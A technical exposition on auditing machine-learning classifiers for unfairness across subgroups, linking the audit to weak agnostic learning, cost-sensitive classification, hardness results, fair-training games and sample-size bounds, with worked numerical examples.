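A learner receives examples, each consisting of a person's attributes and a label of 0 or 1, and looks for a function in G that predicts the labels. In agnostic learning, there may be no function in G that fits the labels perfectly. In weak agnostic learning, the learner only has to beat a coin flip, and only when some function in G does so by a clear margin. G is (ε, ε′)-weakly agnostically learnable if there is an efficient algorithm that, whenever some function in G predicts at least a fraction 1/2 + ε of the labels correctly, returns with high probability a function in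 G that predicts at least a fraction 1/2 + ε′ correctly. For example, with ε = 0.08 and ε′ = 0.02, if some function in G is right at least 58% of the time, the learner must return one that is right at least 52% of the time.

### A badly treated group predicts the decisions

Consider a classifier that accepts half of 1,000 people, with these illustrative counts:

| | People | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
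|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 60 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 440 | 360 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |

The size-weighted gap for women over 60 is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Suppose someone must guess each decision, knowing only whether the person is a woman over 60. Guessing "rejected" for women over 60 and "accepted" for everyone else is right for 140 + 440 = 580 people, or 58%. That beats a coin flip by 8 percentage points, which is twice the size-weighted gap.

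The factor of two is no coincidence. Let w be a group's share of the population, b the base rate and c the covariance of membership and decision, which is the size-weighted gap with a plus sign if the group's acceptance rate is above the base rate and a minus sign if it is below. Then

Pr[g = 1, D = 1] = wb + c,
Pr[g = 0, D = 0] = (1 − w)(1 − b) + c.

Adding the two lines gives the share of people for whom membership matches the decision:

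Pr[D = g] = wb + (1 − w)(1 − b) + 2c.

Hsu and colleagues derived this identity in 2024. When b = 1/2, the first two terms add up to 1/2 for a group of any size, which leaves

Pr[D = g] = 1/2 + 2c.

The equivalence holds if the base rate is 1/2 and the family is closed under negation, meaning that it contains the complement of every group in it.

*From learning to auditing.* The auditor treats each person's decision as a label. If some group has a size-weighted gap of γ, then either the group or its complement predicts the decisions with accuracy 1/2 + 2γ. A (2γ, 2γ′)-weak agnostic learner therefore returns a group with accuracy at least 1/2 + 2γ′. By the identity, this group's gap is at least γ′, so the group is a certificate of unfairness. If the learner returns a less accurate group, the auditor reports that the classifier is fair.

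A learner can use an auditing algorithm by treating the labels as a classifier's decisions and auditing that classifier. If a function in G predicts the labels with accuracy 1/2 + 2γ, its gap is at least γ, so the audit returns a certificate with a gap of at least γ′. Either the certificate or its complement has accuracy of at least 1/2 + 2γ′, and the learner outputs the more accurate of the two.

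The steps that use a group "or its complement" require the family of groups to be closed under negation. Halfspaces are, apart from people exactly on the boundary, but conjunctions are not. For example, the complement of "woman and over 60" is "man or at most 60", which is not a conjunction. Kearns and colleagues consider the assumption harmless because a learner can search for complements by flipping all the labels. Their original theorem is slightly weaker than the version above, losing a factor of two because their proof shows that a group with gap γ′ has accuracy at least 1/2 + γ′ instead of 1/2 + 2γ′.

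The same proof works for false positive rates if the auditor first removes everyone with a true label of 1 and the overall false positive rate is 1/2.

### Other base rates

At other base rates, the most accurate predictor may be useless as a certificate. Suppose an employer accepts 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them come from a group of 100. The group's acceptance rate is 30%, against a base rate of 10%, so its size-weighted gap is 0.02. Guessing "accepted" for the group and "rejected" for everyone else is right for 30 + 830 = 860 applicants, while guessing "rejected" for everyone is right for 900. A learner that only maximizes accuracy would therefore select the empty group over this one, even though the empty group has no gap.

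In the identity, the term wb + (1 − w)(1 − b) now depends on the group's size and favors small groups. The hardness results still hold, because an audit has to work for every classifier, including those that accept half the population. But because of this dependence, an auditor needs more than an ordinary accuracy-maximizing learner.

Hsu and colleagues solve the problem for halfspaces by comparing only groups of the same size, for which the extra term is constant. The auditor runs a learner once for each of many sizes. If the sizes range from 10% to 90% of the population in 800 equal steps, the best group found has a gap within 0.002 of the largest in that range, apart from the learner's own error. The method requires continuously distributed attributes, so that moving a halfspace's threshold can produce a group of any size.

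### A sum over individuals

The other solution gives people different weights. In a dataset of n people, let Dᵢ be person i's decision and gᵢ their membership. The covariance is

c = (1/n) × Σᵢ gᵢ × (Dᵢ − b).

Each accepted member adds (1 − b)/n and each rejected member subtracts b/n, whoever else is in the group. This works because weighting by size cancels the division by the number of members. The search for the worst group is therefore an instance of cost-sensitive classification, in which each person i has a cost cᵢ⁰ for receiving the label 0 and a cost cᵢ¹ for receiving the label 1. The goal is to find the function in a family with the lowest total cost. To find the group with the largest positive covariance, the auditor sets

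cᵢ⁰ = 0, cᵢ¹ = (b − Dᵢ)/n.

The total cost of a group is then −c. In the employer example, including an accepted applicant costs −0.0009 and including a rejected one costs 0.0001. The group of 100 has a total cost of 30 × (−0.0009) + 70 × 0.0001 = −0.02, which is lower than the empty group's cost of 0.

If the family is closed under negation, a single call finds the worst group, because a group with a large negative covariance has a complement with an equally large positive one. For conjunctions, which are not closed under negation, the auditor makes a second call with the signs reversed. To audit false positive rates, the auditor gives zero weight to people with a true label of 1 and replaces b with the overall false positive rate for everyone else.

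Kearns and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Zadrozny and colleagues that cost-sensitive classification is no harder than agnostic learning, up to polynomial factors. The reduction resamples people in proportion to the difference between their two costs and gives each the lower-cost label. In the employer example, the 100 accepted applicants have a weight of 0.9 each and the 900 rejected ones a weight of 0.1 each, so both sets have a total weight of 90. The resampled dataset therefore has a base rate of 1/2, where accuracy and unfairness again rank groups the same way. On this dataset, membership in the group of 100 predicts decisions with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for the empty group. However, resampling changes the distribution of the attributes, which can invalidate learning methods designed for a particular distribution.

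### How hard the search is in the worst case

Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time audit works on every distribution for subgroups defined by conjunctions, halfspaces or polynomial thresholds of bounded degree. Woodworth and colleagues had already shown that training a linear classifier with equal false positive rates can be hard. Kearns and colleagues show that even checking a finished classifier is hard when there are too many groups to list.

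The strongest evidence that conjunctions and halfspaces are hard to learn agnostically comes from Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*. They show that, for any constant ε above zero, it is NP-hard to find even a halfspace that predicts a fraction 1/2 + ε of the labels correctly when some conjunction predicts a fraction 1 − ε correctly. Computer scientists generally assume that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms.

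In a hard instance, the base rate must be within ε of 1/2, since otherwise guessing the more common label would be accurate enough. By the identity, the conjunction then has a size-weighted gap above 1/4 − ε, close to the maximum of 1/4. But if an efficient auditor could always find a halfspace with a gap of at least ε, that halfspace or its complement would predict the label correctly for at least a fraction 1/2 + ε, which the hardness result rules out. With ε = 0.01, no efficient audit can guarantee finding a halfspace with a gap of at least 0.01, even when some conjunction has a gap above 0.24. The same limit applies to audits that search for conjunctions, because every conjunction is a halfspace and so is its complement.

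Hsu and colleagues define a non-constructive audit, which only reports whether an unfair group exists, without providing a certificate. These audits are intractable too, because the proof by Feldman and colleagues shows that it is also hard to distinguish data that some conjunction classifies almost perfectly from data on which no halfspace does noticeably better than a coin flip.

A polynomial threshold is a generalized halfspace that can also give weight to products of attributes, and its degree limits how many attributes each product contains. For example, if we code black as 1 and white as −1, and man as 1 and woman as −1, the product of the two is positive exactly for black men and white women. A polynomial threshold of degree two can therefore describe this group, but no halfspace can. *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas,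 O'Donnell and colleagues, 2010) proves hardness for every constant degree, but the proof relies on the Unique Games Conjecture, an assumption about the difficulty of approximately solving certain constraint problems. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket, 2017) proves without this conjecture that, even when a halfspace fits nearly all the labels, finding a polynomial threshold of any fixed degree that beats a coin flip by a constant margin is NP-hard.

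These results all restrict the form of the learner's output. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) allows improper learning, in which the output can be any function. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, an assumption that also underlies much of modern cryptography. If so, no efficient learner does noticeably better than random guessing on every distribution for which some halfspace is almost always right. An auditor therefore can't avoid this hardness by accepting certificates from a richer family.

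### What the hardness results leave open

Perfectly consistent discrimination is easy to detect. If an employer rejected every woman over 60 and no one else, standard learning methods would quickly find the rule. Feldman and colleagues note that conjunctions and halfspaces remain learnable even if random errors flip some of the labels. The problem becomes hard when the exceptions to the rule form a misleading pattern. The theorems allow for such patterns, but real data may not contain them.

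Small families are also easy to audit, because the auditor can check every group. For the 59,049 conjunctions of ten attributes and a sample of 293,500 people, a simple search requires about 17 billion membership checks, which take a few seconds on a machine that performs ten billion per second. With thirty attributes, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ conjunctions, and a search with the same precision would take nearly 500 years. Allowing at most four of the thirty attributes in a conjunction leaves 472,761 groups, which the machine can check in under a minute. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) describe the field as making steady progress on families small enough to enumerate but little on exponentially large ones. Their hardness results extend to Gaussian data.

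Some methods for conjunctions are faster than enumeration, though they still take exponential time. Feldman and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kalai and colleagues that agnostically learns conjunctions of n attributes in time 2^Õ(√n), while enumeration takes time proportional to 3^n. The algorithm outputs a more complicated function than a conjunction, so an auditor who used it might get a certificate that is hard to interpret.

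The equivalence holds for each distribution separately. If logistic regression or boosting can predict a classifier's decisions from protected attributes on some dataset, it can audit that classifier on that dataset, even if auditing is hard in the worst case. Anyone can verify an unfair group by counting once the audit has found it, but an audit that finds none may have missed one. Hsu and colleagues warn that this can also happen with commercial solvers for integer programs. Although these often work well in practice, numerical errors and shortcuts in the search can make them wrongly report that no unfair group exists.

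### The same equivalence for multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently proved a similar result for risk scores. Without further assumptions about the family, each search in their correction algorithm takes time proportional to the number of groups.

A weak agnostic learner can replace this search. For each score level, the algorithm labels everyone at that level with half the difference between score and outcome, and everyone else with 0. If the score is wrong for some large group at that level, membership in the group correlates with these labels or their negatives, so the learner must return a function that also correlates with them. That function need not describe a group in the family, but the algorithm can still use it to adjust the scores. Each adjustment reduces the mean squared error, so the number of rounds is bounded.

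Conversely, multicalibration provides a weak agnostic learner. The labels are 1 and −1, and scores lie between these values. If one label is clearly more common, predicting it for everyone is good enough. Otherwise, the learner computes a multicalibrated score and predicts 1 where the score is positive and −1 where it is negative. If membership in some large group correlates with the labels, the group's average label must differ from zero. The scores are calibrated within the group, so they must reflect this difference, and their signs therefore predict the labels better than chance. Under cryptographic assumptions, achieving multicalibration therefore takes at least |G|^t time in the worst case, for some constant t > 0.

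Agnostic learning does not require multicalibration. Calibrated multiaccuracy also suffices, but *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither calibration nor multiaccuracy is necessary. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and no group in the family helps to predict who they are. A score of 1/2 for everyone then does about as well as any rule based on one group. Raising the score to 1 for those who repay can only improve the predictions, but it raises the average score to 0.75, above the repayment rate of 0.5. A score can therefore compete with the best rule in the family and still be wrong on average for the whole population.

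### Training as a game between a Learner and an Auditor

An efficient audit would also make it possible to train fair classifiers. Kearns and colleagues look for the most accurate classifier whose size-weighted gap in false positive rates is at most γ for every group in G. They allow randomized classifiers, which draw a rule at random from a class H each time they make a decision. Let err(D) be the error rate of a randomized classifier D, FP(D) its overall false positive rate and FP(D, g) its rate in group g. Let w_g be the share of the population that belongs to the group and has a true label of 0. The problem is to minimize err(D) subject to two constraints for each group:

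Φ₊(D, g) = w_g × (FP(D) − FP(D, g)) − γ ≤ 0,
Φ₋(D, g) = w_g × (FP(D, g) − FP(D)) − γ ≤ 0.

A solution always exists if H contains a rule that accepts everyone or one that rejects everyone, since either rule satisfies all the constraints. Even an infinite family of subgroups produces a finite number of constraints, because a family of VC dimension d can divide n people in at most O(n^d) ways.

The Lagrangian turns the constraints into penalties with non-negative weights λ:

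L(D, λ) = err(D) + Σ_g (λ_g⁺ × Φ₊(D, g) + λ_g⁻ × Φ₋(D, g)).

This defines a zero-sum game. The Learner chooses D to make L small, and the Auditor chooses weights, whose sum is at most C, to make L large. Randomization makes L linear in each player's choice, so the game has an equilibrium. If neither player can gain more than ν by deviating, the classifier's error is within 2ν of the optimum and each group's gap is at most γ + (1 + 2ν)/C. A larger C gives a stricter fairness guarantee but slows convergence.

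The Auditor's best response is to put the whole weight C on the constraint that the Learner violates most, or to set all weights to zero if the Learner violates none. Finding that constraint is an audit. With FP(D) as the overall rate and D(Xᵢ) as person i's probability of acceptance, the costs for finding the group with the most unusually low false positive rate are

cᵢ⁰ = 0, cᵢ¹ = (D(Xᵢ) − FP(D))/n if yᵢ = 0, and cᵢ¹ = 0 if yᵢ = 1.

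A second call with the opposite signs finds the group with the most unusually high rate.

The Learner's best response is also a cost-sensitive classification problem, this time over H. Rejecting a person costs 0. Accepting someone with a true label of 1 costs −1/n, because it avoids an error. Accepting someone with a true label of 0 costs

cᵢ¹ = (1/n) × (1 + Σ_g (λ_g⁺ − λ_g⁻) × (Pr[g = 1 | y = 0] − gᵢ)).

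In the lending example at the start, women make up 40% of the 500 applicants who would default, and their false positive rate is 16%, against 28% overall. Suppose the Auditor puts a weight of 2 on the constraint that this rate is too low. The Learner's costs of accepting each kind of applicant, multiplied by n, change as follows:

| Applicant | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
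| Would repay | −1 | −1 |
| Woman who would default | 1 | 1 + 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −0.2 |
| Man who would default | 1 | 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 |

The Learner now gains slightly from lending to women who would default, and loses more than before from lending to men who would default. It can now satisfy the constraint by wrongly approving loans to women, which is one reason to ask, before running the algorithm, whether equal false positive rates are the right goal.

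### Provable convergence and fictitious play

The provable version of the algorithm uses Follow the Perturbed Leader. In each round, the Learner adds random noise to the total losses from previous rounds and chooses the classifier that minimizes the result. The noise makes the Learner's choices change less abruptly, and over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best fixed classifier in hindsight. The Auditor plays an approximate best response in each round. By a theorem of Freund and Schapire, the players' average choices then approach an equilibrium. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting classifier's error is within ν of the optimum and every group's gap is at most γ plus a constant times ν.

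The number of rounds in their proof is polynomial:

T = 4√n × ln(2/δ) / ν⁴.

For the 1,994 communities in their dataset, with ν = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 66 billion rounds. Each round also requires many cost-sensitive classification calls, because the algorithm cannot write down the Learner's distribution over classifiers and has to estimate it by sampling.

Kearns and colleagues therefore used fictitious play in their experiments. In each round, both players make a best response to the average of the opponent's past choices, which takes one call per player and no random sampling. Fictitious play also converges to an equilibrium, but only in the limit, and they have no polynomial bound on how long it takes. They also set C to 10, for which the general theorem would allow gaps of up to 0.1 above γ even at an exact equilibrium, although the tolerances they tested were below 0.03. So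 evidence that the practical version produces fair classifiers has to come from measuring the results.

### The missing oracle

Both versions assume two oracles, one for H and one for G. An oracle here is a subroutine that always solves the cost-sensitive classification problem exactly. The hardness results rule out an efficient oracle for conjunctions or halfspaces that works on all data. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that such oracles do not exist in practice. They replace each oracle with two linear regressions, one predicting the cost of labeling a person 0 and the other the cost of labeling them 1, and choose the label with the lower predicted cost. Hsu and colleagues point out that this heuristic has no guarantee even in principle, and that nearly all work on correcting unfairness across subgroups assumes an oracle of this kind.

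A poor substitute for an exact oracle does more harm when the Auditor uses it. If only the Learner's oracle is imperfect, the final classifier may be less accurate than necessary or violate the fairness constraints, but an exact audit would reveal any violation. If the Auditor's heuristic misses a badly treated group, the Learner incurs no penalty for that group. Training can then appear to converge to a fair classifier, and a final check with the same heuristic may miss the group again.

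## Auditing ratios and conditional rates

The search for the largest size-weighted gap is a sum over individuals, in which each person adds a fixed amount whoever else is in the group. A group's acceptance rate is not a sum but a quotient,

Σᵢ gᵢDᵢ / Σᵢ gᵢ,

and the effect of one more member depends on the others. Adding a rejected person to a group of two, one of them accepted, lowers the rate from 50% to 33%. Adding the same person to a group of 1,000 with 500 accepted lowers it only to 49.95%. No fixed cost for including that person fits both cases, so an auditor who wants the worst conditional gap or the worst ratio to the base rate cannot use the cost-sensitive method directly.

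The quotient also has a trivial minimum, because a single rejected person is a group with an acceptance rate of 0 and therefore a ratio of 0. A conjunction can isolate anyone whose combination of attributes is unique, and a halfspace can isolate people at the edge of the data. Huang and Juba (2025) face the same problem in *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution*, where they look for a subgroup in which a simple rule predicts well. They note that without a minimum size, a group of one person is a perfect but statistically meaningless solution. An audit of conditional rates therefore needs a minimum group size, which weighting by group size would make unnecessary.

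### Testing one threshold at a time

The quotient disappears if the auditor fixes a threshold t and asks only whether some group's rate lies above it. Multiplying Pr[D = 1 | g = 1] > t by the group's share of the population gives

Pr[D = 1, g = 1] − t × Pr[g = 1] > 0.

So some group has an acceptance rate above t exactly when the maximum of the left side over the family is positive. In a dataset of n people, the left side is

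(1/n) × Σᵢ gᵢ × (Dᵢ − t),

which is a sum over individuals again. One cost-sensitive classification call maximizes it, with cᵢ⁰ = 0 and cᵢ¹ = (t − Dᵢ)/n. These are the costs for the size-weighted gap with t in place of the base rate b. To look for rates below t, the auditor reverses the signs.

For a minimum ratio of 0.8 to the base rate, the threshold is t = 0.8b. For a conditional gap of 10 points, it is b − 0.1 or b + 0.1. The four-fifths rule compares groups with the best-treated group, so the auditor must first find the highest rate and then search for groups with rates below four-fifths of it. To find the lowest rate in the family, the auditor can set t to the rate of the group just found and search again. Each new group has a strictly lower rate than the last, so when an exact search finds no more groups, the last one found has the lowest rate in the family.

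Fixing t does not enforce the size floor, however. For a group with rate r, the search for low rates maximizes Pr[g = 1] × (t − r), so it weighs size against severity, and the balance depends on t. Take a base rate of 20%, a size floor of 5% and two groups:

| | Share of population | Acceptance rate | Value at t = 0.16 | Value at t = 0.105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1% | 0% | 0.0016 | 0.00105 |
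| Group B | 10% | 10% | 0.0060 | 0.00050 |

The search returns group B at t = 0.16 and group A at t = 0.105, but group A is below the size floor. An auditor who discarded group A would wrongly conclude that no sufficiently large group has a rate below 10.5%.

The search must therefore be limited to groups at or above the size floor, φ. An integer program can do this with one more linear constraint, Σᵢ gᵢ ≥ φn. For halfspaces, the size-by-size search of Hsu and colleagues also works, because groups of equal size have the same denominator. But the steps between sizes must be much finer for small groups, because adding 0.1% of the population to a group that makes up 1% can change its rate by up to 9 percentage points.

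### Ratios in integer programs

Němeček and colleagues avoid ratio measures because integer programs need linear constraints. In the search for the worst group, the variables are the memberships gᵢ, and a rate is one sum of variables divided by another. When the solver is used to train a classifier, the variables include the decisions Dᵢ, and the ratio between two groups' rates again divides one expression in the variables by another.

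This rules out minimizing or maximizing a ratio directly, but a fixed limit on the ratio is linear. During a search, the auditor knows b, and the condition Σᵢ gᵢDᵢ < 0.8b × Σᵢ gᵢ is linear in the memberships. During training, the base rate changes with the classifier, but for any given group with n_g members the requirement

(1/n_g) × Σᵢ gᵢDᵢ ≥ 0.8 × (1/n) × Σᵢ Dᵢ

is linear in the decisions on both sides.

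The training method of Němeček and colleagues already uses a fixed limit on unfairness, γ. Whenever the solver proposes a classifier, a second program searches for a group whose unfairness exceeds γ. If it finds one, the solver adds a constraint for that group and continues. In their experiments, the second program searched for any group above γ, not the worst one. The same procedure would work with a minimum ratio and a minimum group size. Their other objection to ratios, that small groups contain too little data, is harder to answer.

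### How small errors grow

If the search oracle returns a group whose value is within ε of the best, the loss is at most ε for the size-weighted gap but can be much larger for a conditional rate.

Let r* be the lowest acceptance rate among groups that meet the floor φ, and suppose the auditor has reached the threshold t = r*. The best possible value of Pr[g = 1] × (r* − r) is then 0, which the worst group attains. A group with rate r that the oracle returns instead has a value of at least −ε, so

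r − r* ≤ ε / Pr[g = 1] ≤ ε/φ.

Dividing by the base rate gives the error in the ratio:

r/b − r*/b ≤ ε/(φb).

With a floor of 1% and a base rate of 2%, the oracle's error grows by a factor of 5,000 in the ratio. An error of 0.0001, which hardly matters for the size-weighted gap, could lead an auditor to report a worst ratio of 0.75 when the true worst ratio is 0.25. To find the ratio to within 0.2, the oracle's error must be at most 0.00004, or four acceptances in a dataset of 100,000 people.

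### How much data a ratio needs

Sampling error grows in the same way, but the auditor can avoid part of this growth by using a different inequality. Suppose the floor is still 1% and the base rate is still 2%, and the allowed error is 20% of the base rate. For a group at the floor, about 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of the population is both in the group and accepted, and the auditor must estimate this share to within 0.00004.

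An additive bound such as Hoeffding's inequality requires on the order of 1/ε² people for an error of ε. Here that is 1/0.00004², or 625 million. The bound is wasteful because it allows for as much random variation as a coin flip has, and rare events vary far less. The Chernoff bound limits the relative error instead. For a relative error of η it requires on the order of

1/(φ × b × η²) = 1/(0.01 × 0.02 × 0.04) = 125,000

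people. A sample of this size contains about 1,250 members of the group. If the classifier treats them like everyone else, it accepts about 25 of them, give or take √25 = 5, which is the permitted 20%.

Zhang, Mathew and Juba prove a relative bound for a whole family of groups in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning to Perform Exception-Tolerant Abduction*. Both figures omit constants and a factor logarithmic in the number of groups. For |G| groups and failure probability δ, the omitted factors are ln(2|G|/δ)/2 for the additive bound and 3 × ln(2|G|/δ) for the relative one, if the auditor knows the group sizes and the base rate.

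| | Before constants and logarithms | All conjunctions of ten attributes, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Additive bound | 625 million | 4.6 billion |
| Relative bound | 125,000 | 5.5 million |

Few employers have records of 5.5 million applicants, though a national agency might. If the base rate were 50%, the relative bound would require only 220,000 people.

### Groups that are never accepted

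Auditing is easy in the extreme case where a group's acceptance rate is exactly zero. The numerator of the quotient is then zero whatever the denominator, so the auditor only has to find a large enough group with no accepted members. *Learning Abductive Reasoning Using Random Examples* (Juba, 2016) gives a simple method for the related task of finding a common condition under which some event (in an audit, rejection) always or almost always happens.

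The method is elimination, which Juba traces back to John Stuart Mill. It searches for unions of short conjunctions, such as "women over 60, or renters without a degree", where each conjunction has at most k attributes:

1. List every conjunction of at most k attribute values.
2. For each accepted person in the sample, delete every conjunction that the person satisfies.
3. Return the union of the conjunctions that remain.

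In an example with 500 applicants, three binary attributes and k = 2, there are 6 conjunctions with one attribute value and 12 with two. The classifier accepts about half of the applicants in most categories but no women over 60.

| Applicants | Number | Accepted | Conjunctions newly deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 60 or under, renter | 80 | 40 | "woman", "60 or under", "renter" and their three pairs | 12 |
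| Man, over 60, owner | 50 | 25 | "man", "over 60", "owner" and their three pairs | 6 |
| Man, 60 or under, renter | 70 | 35 | "man, 60 or under"; "man, renter" | 4 |
| Woman, 60 or under, owner | 120 | 60 | "woman, owner"; "60 or under, owner" | 2 |
| Man, 60 or under, owner | 80 | 40 | none | 2 |
| Woman, over 60, renter | 40 | 0 | none | 2 |
| Woman, over 60, owner | 60 | 0 | none | 2 |

Two conjunctions remain, "woman over 60" and "renter over 60". The second remains only because the sample contains no men over 60 who rent. If it included even one such man who was accepted, the method would remove that conjunction. Juba's method can also leave conjunctions that nobody in the sample satisfies, which an auditor can remove by setting a minimum size for each conjunction.

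The proof that elimination works has two steps. An accepted person never belongs to a group that the classifier always rejects, so the conjunctions that make up such a group survive, and the result is at least as large as the group. Now consider any union that covers a share φ of the population but has an acceptance rate above r. Each person in the sample is an accepted member of it with probability above φr, so the chance that m people include no such member is below (1 − φr)^m. If there are N short conjunctions, they form at most 2^N unions, and a sample of

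m ≥ (1/(φr)) × (N × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

people rules out all the bad ones with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten yes-or-no attributes and k = 2, N is 200. For φ = 5%, r = 1% and 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 283,000 people. If the auditor wants a single conjunction as a certificate and not a union, about 16,600 are enough, because there are only 200 candidates to rule out.

### Exceptions to the rule

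Elimination is sensitive to single exceptions. If the lender in the example had accepted one of the 100 women over 60 and rejected the other 99, the method would still have deleted the conjunction. Juba addresses this by deleting a conjunction only when its accepted members exceed a small share of the sample.

This works well for one short conjunction, though the auditor could also just list all 200 and calculate their rates. Unions are harder because each surviving conjunction may contain a few accepted people, and if these are different people each time, the union contains them all. Juba proves that if the best union has an acceptance rate of r, the tolerant method's result has a rate of at most on the order of n^k × r, where n is the number of attributes. Juba roughly estimates a rate of 10% for about 100 conjunctions with exceptions in 0.1% of cases.

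Zhang and colleagues reduce the factor from n^k to about its square root, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their method minimizes the quotient itself, subject to a minimum group size. Its core is a greedy rule that repeatedly adds the conjunction with the fewest accepted members per newly covered person. On artificial data in which a random halfspace determined the outcomes, the tolerant elimination method never did better than the trivial group of everyone, while the new method found groups with substantially fewer exceptions.

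### Long conjunctions are hard even without exceptions

The value of k has to be small because the number of conjunctions of up to k attributes grows as n^k. If conjunctions can combine any number of attributes, the problem is hard even when the classifier rejects every member of the group.

Standard methods quickly find an employer who rejects every woman over 60 and no one else, because the conjunction "woman and over 60" explains every decision. A one-sided search is harder because the classifier may treat people outside the group according to any rule, so the auditor learns little from their rejections.

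Juba's proof uses this freedom. Suppose a classifier rejects about half the population, namely everyone who satisfies at least one of s long conjunctions. At least one conjunction must then cover roughly 1/(2s) of the population or more, and the classifier rejects everyone in it. An efficient auditor could find a group of reasonable size with a rejection rate of at least 75%. Predicting "rejected" inside this group and the more common decision outside it is right more than half the time. If the group covers 4% of the population, for example, the accuracy is at least 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 51%. Boosting, a standard technique, turns such a slight advantage into an accurate predictor. The auditor could therefore be used to learn any union of conjunctions from examples, a problem that Leslie Valiant posed in 1984. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz later showed that no efficient algorithm can solve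 it if certain random logic puzzles are as hard as they seem.

*Hardness of improper one-sided learning of conjunctions for all uniformly falsifiable CSPs* (Durgin and Juba, 2018) connects the audit to such puzzles more directly. A puzzle is a long list of constraints, each on k yes-or-no variables. The reduction treats the puzzle's constraints as accepted people and adds a similar number of random constraints as rejected people. If the puzzle has a solution, a conjunction describes the constraints whose terms are all false under that solution. These constraints violate the puzzle's rule, so none of them is in the puzzle, but about one in 2^k of the random constraints is of this kind. The conjunction therefore describes a group of rejected people only. If the puzzle is itself random, the decisions are independent of the attributes and no such group exists, so an efficient auditor could tell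 solvable puzzles from random ones. The result covers a large class of puzzles, so it would still hold if someone found a fast method for a few of them. It also holds when the auditor may return a group of any form.

The evidence of hardness is even stronger if the certificate must be a conjunction. Durgin and Juba cite a proof by Pitt and Valiant that finding the largest conjunction without exceptions is NP-hard. Bshouty and Burroughs noted that finding one whose size is within a factor of n^(1−γ) of the largest is also NP-hard, for any constant γ > 0.

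### Positive-reliable learning with halfspaces

Halfspaces can express conjunctions, so they are no easier to audit on arbitrary data. Researchers have made progress by assuming that the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction) and that the halfspaces are homogeneous, meaning their boundary passes through the center of the data. Every such group contains exactly half the population, so no minimum group size is needed, and the conditional rate is twice the share of the population that is both in the group and accepted.

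Positive-reliable learning is the task of finding the group with the highest share of positive labels. With "rejected" as the positive label, this is the group with the lowest acceptance rate. Write a for the acceptance rate inside a homogeneous halfspace. By the identity Pr[D = g] = wb + (1 − w)(1 − b) + 2c, with w = 1/2 and c = (a − b)/2, someone who guesses "rejected" inside it and "accepted" outside is wrong about a share of the population equal to

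a + 1/2 − b.

The guesser's error and the acceptance rate therefore differ by a constant, 1/2 − b, so a halfspace whose error is within 0.01 of the lowest also has an acceptance rate within 0.01 of the lowest. Multiplicative guarantees on the error do not carry over to the rate when the base rate b is below 50%. Suppose the base rate is 30% and the worst halfspace has an acceptance rate of 1%. The lowest error is then 21%. A learner guaranteed to have at most twice the lowest error may return a halfspace with an error of 42% and an acceptance rate of 22%. The auditor would then find a gap of 8 percentage points from the base rate, when the largest gap is 29. At base rates of 50% or more, the constant is zero or negative, so a halfspace with at most twice the lowest error also has at most twice the lowest acceptance rate.

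*Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces* (Huang and Juba, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithm with a multiplicative guarantee for this problem. The algorithm represents a halfspace by an arrow that points into it from the center. At each step, it averages the positions of the accepted people inside the current halfspace and turns the arrow away from that average. It ignores everyone outside, where the classifier may do anything. The algorithm runs twice, from opposite starting directions, because one of the two must be within 90 degrees of the best arrow. It then keeps the halfspace with the fewest accepted members in a separate sample.

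If opt is the lowest acceptance rate of any homogeneous halfspace, the algorithm finds one with a rate of at most √opt, up to logarithmic factors. The approximation factor is about 1/√opt, which gets worse as opt falls and the discrimination becomes more severe, although the bound on the rate still falls.

| Lowest rate (opt) | √opt | opt^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
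| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

The last column describes the algorithm in Huang and Juba's personalized prediction paper. The algorithm works for a broader family of "well-behaved" distributions and has an approximation factor on the order of opt^(−3/4). The halfspace it returns must contain a given person, so an auditor could use it to investigate a complaint by checking whether the complainant belongs to some badly treated group.

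These guarantees are weak in practice. With the constants and logarithms from the proof, the Gaussian algorithm's bound is about 6% when the lowest rate is 0.01%, and above 50% when the lowest rate is 1%. The required sample also grows as d/ε⁶, where d is the number of attributes and ε is the share of the population that may be both accepted and in the best halfspace. At ε = 0.01, that is a trillion people per attribute. The theorem shows that polynomial time is enough, but an auditor would have to rely on the algorithm doing much better than its worst case.

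An additive guarantee has limits too. In 2025 Huang and Juba proved a hardness result for general halfspaces under restrictions on group size, and in 2026 they extended it to homogeneous halfspaces. Under the Learning With Errors assumption, which underlies much of modern cryptography, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a homogeneous halfspace whose rate is within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the best, for any constant c above zero. In the hard cases, the best halfspace's rate differs only slightly from 50%. The 2025 algorithms are useful only when the rate is close to zero, so they do not conflict with the hardness results.

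The question is open between these extremes. Huang and Juba know of no hardness result for multiplicative guarantees in positive-reliable learning, so a constant approximation factor may still be possible. They suggest that additive guarantees may become harder to achieve for halfspaces whose boundary lies further from the center. Such groups are smaller, so an algorithm would have to detect a weaker signal to find them.

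## Additive and multiplicative guarantees when the data are Gaussian

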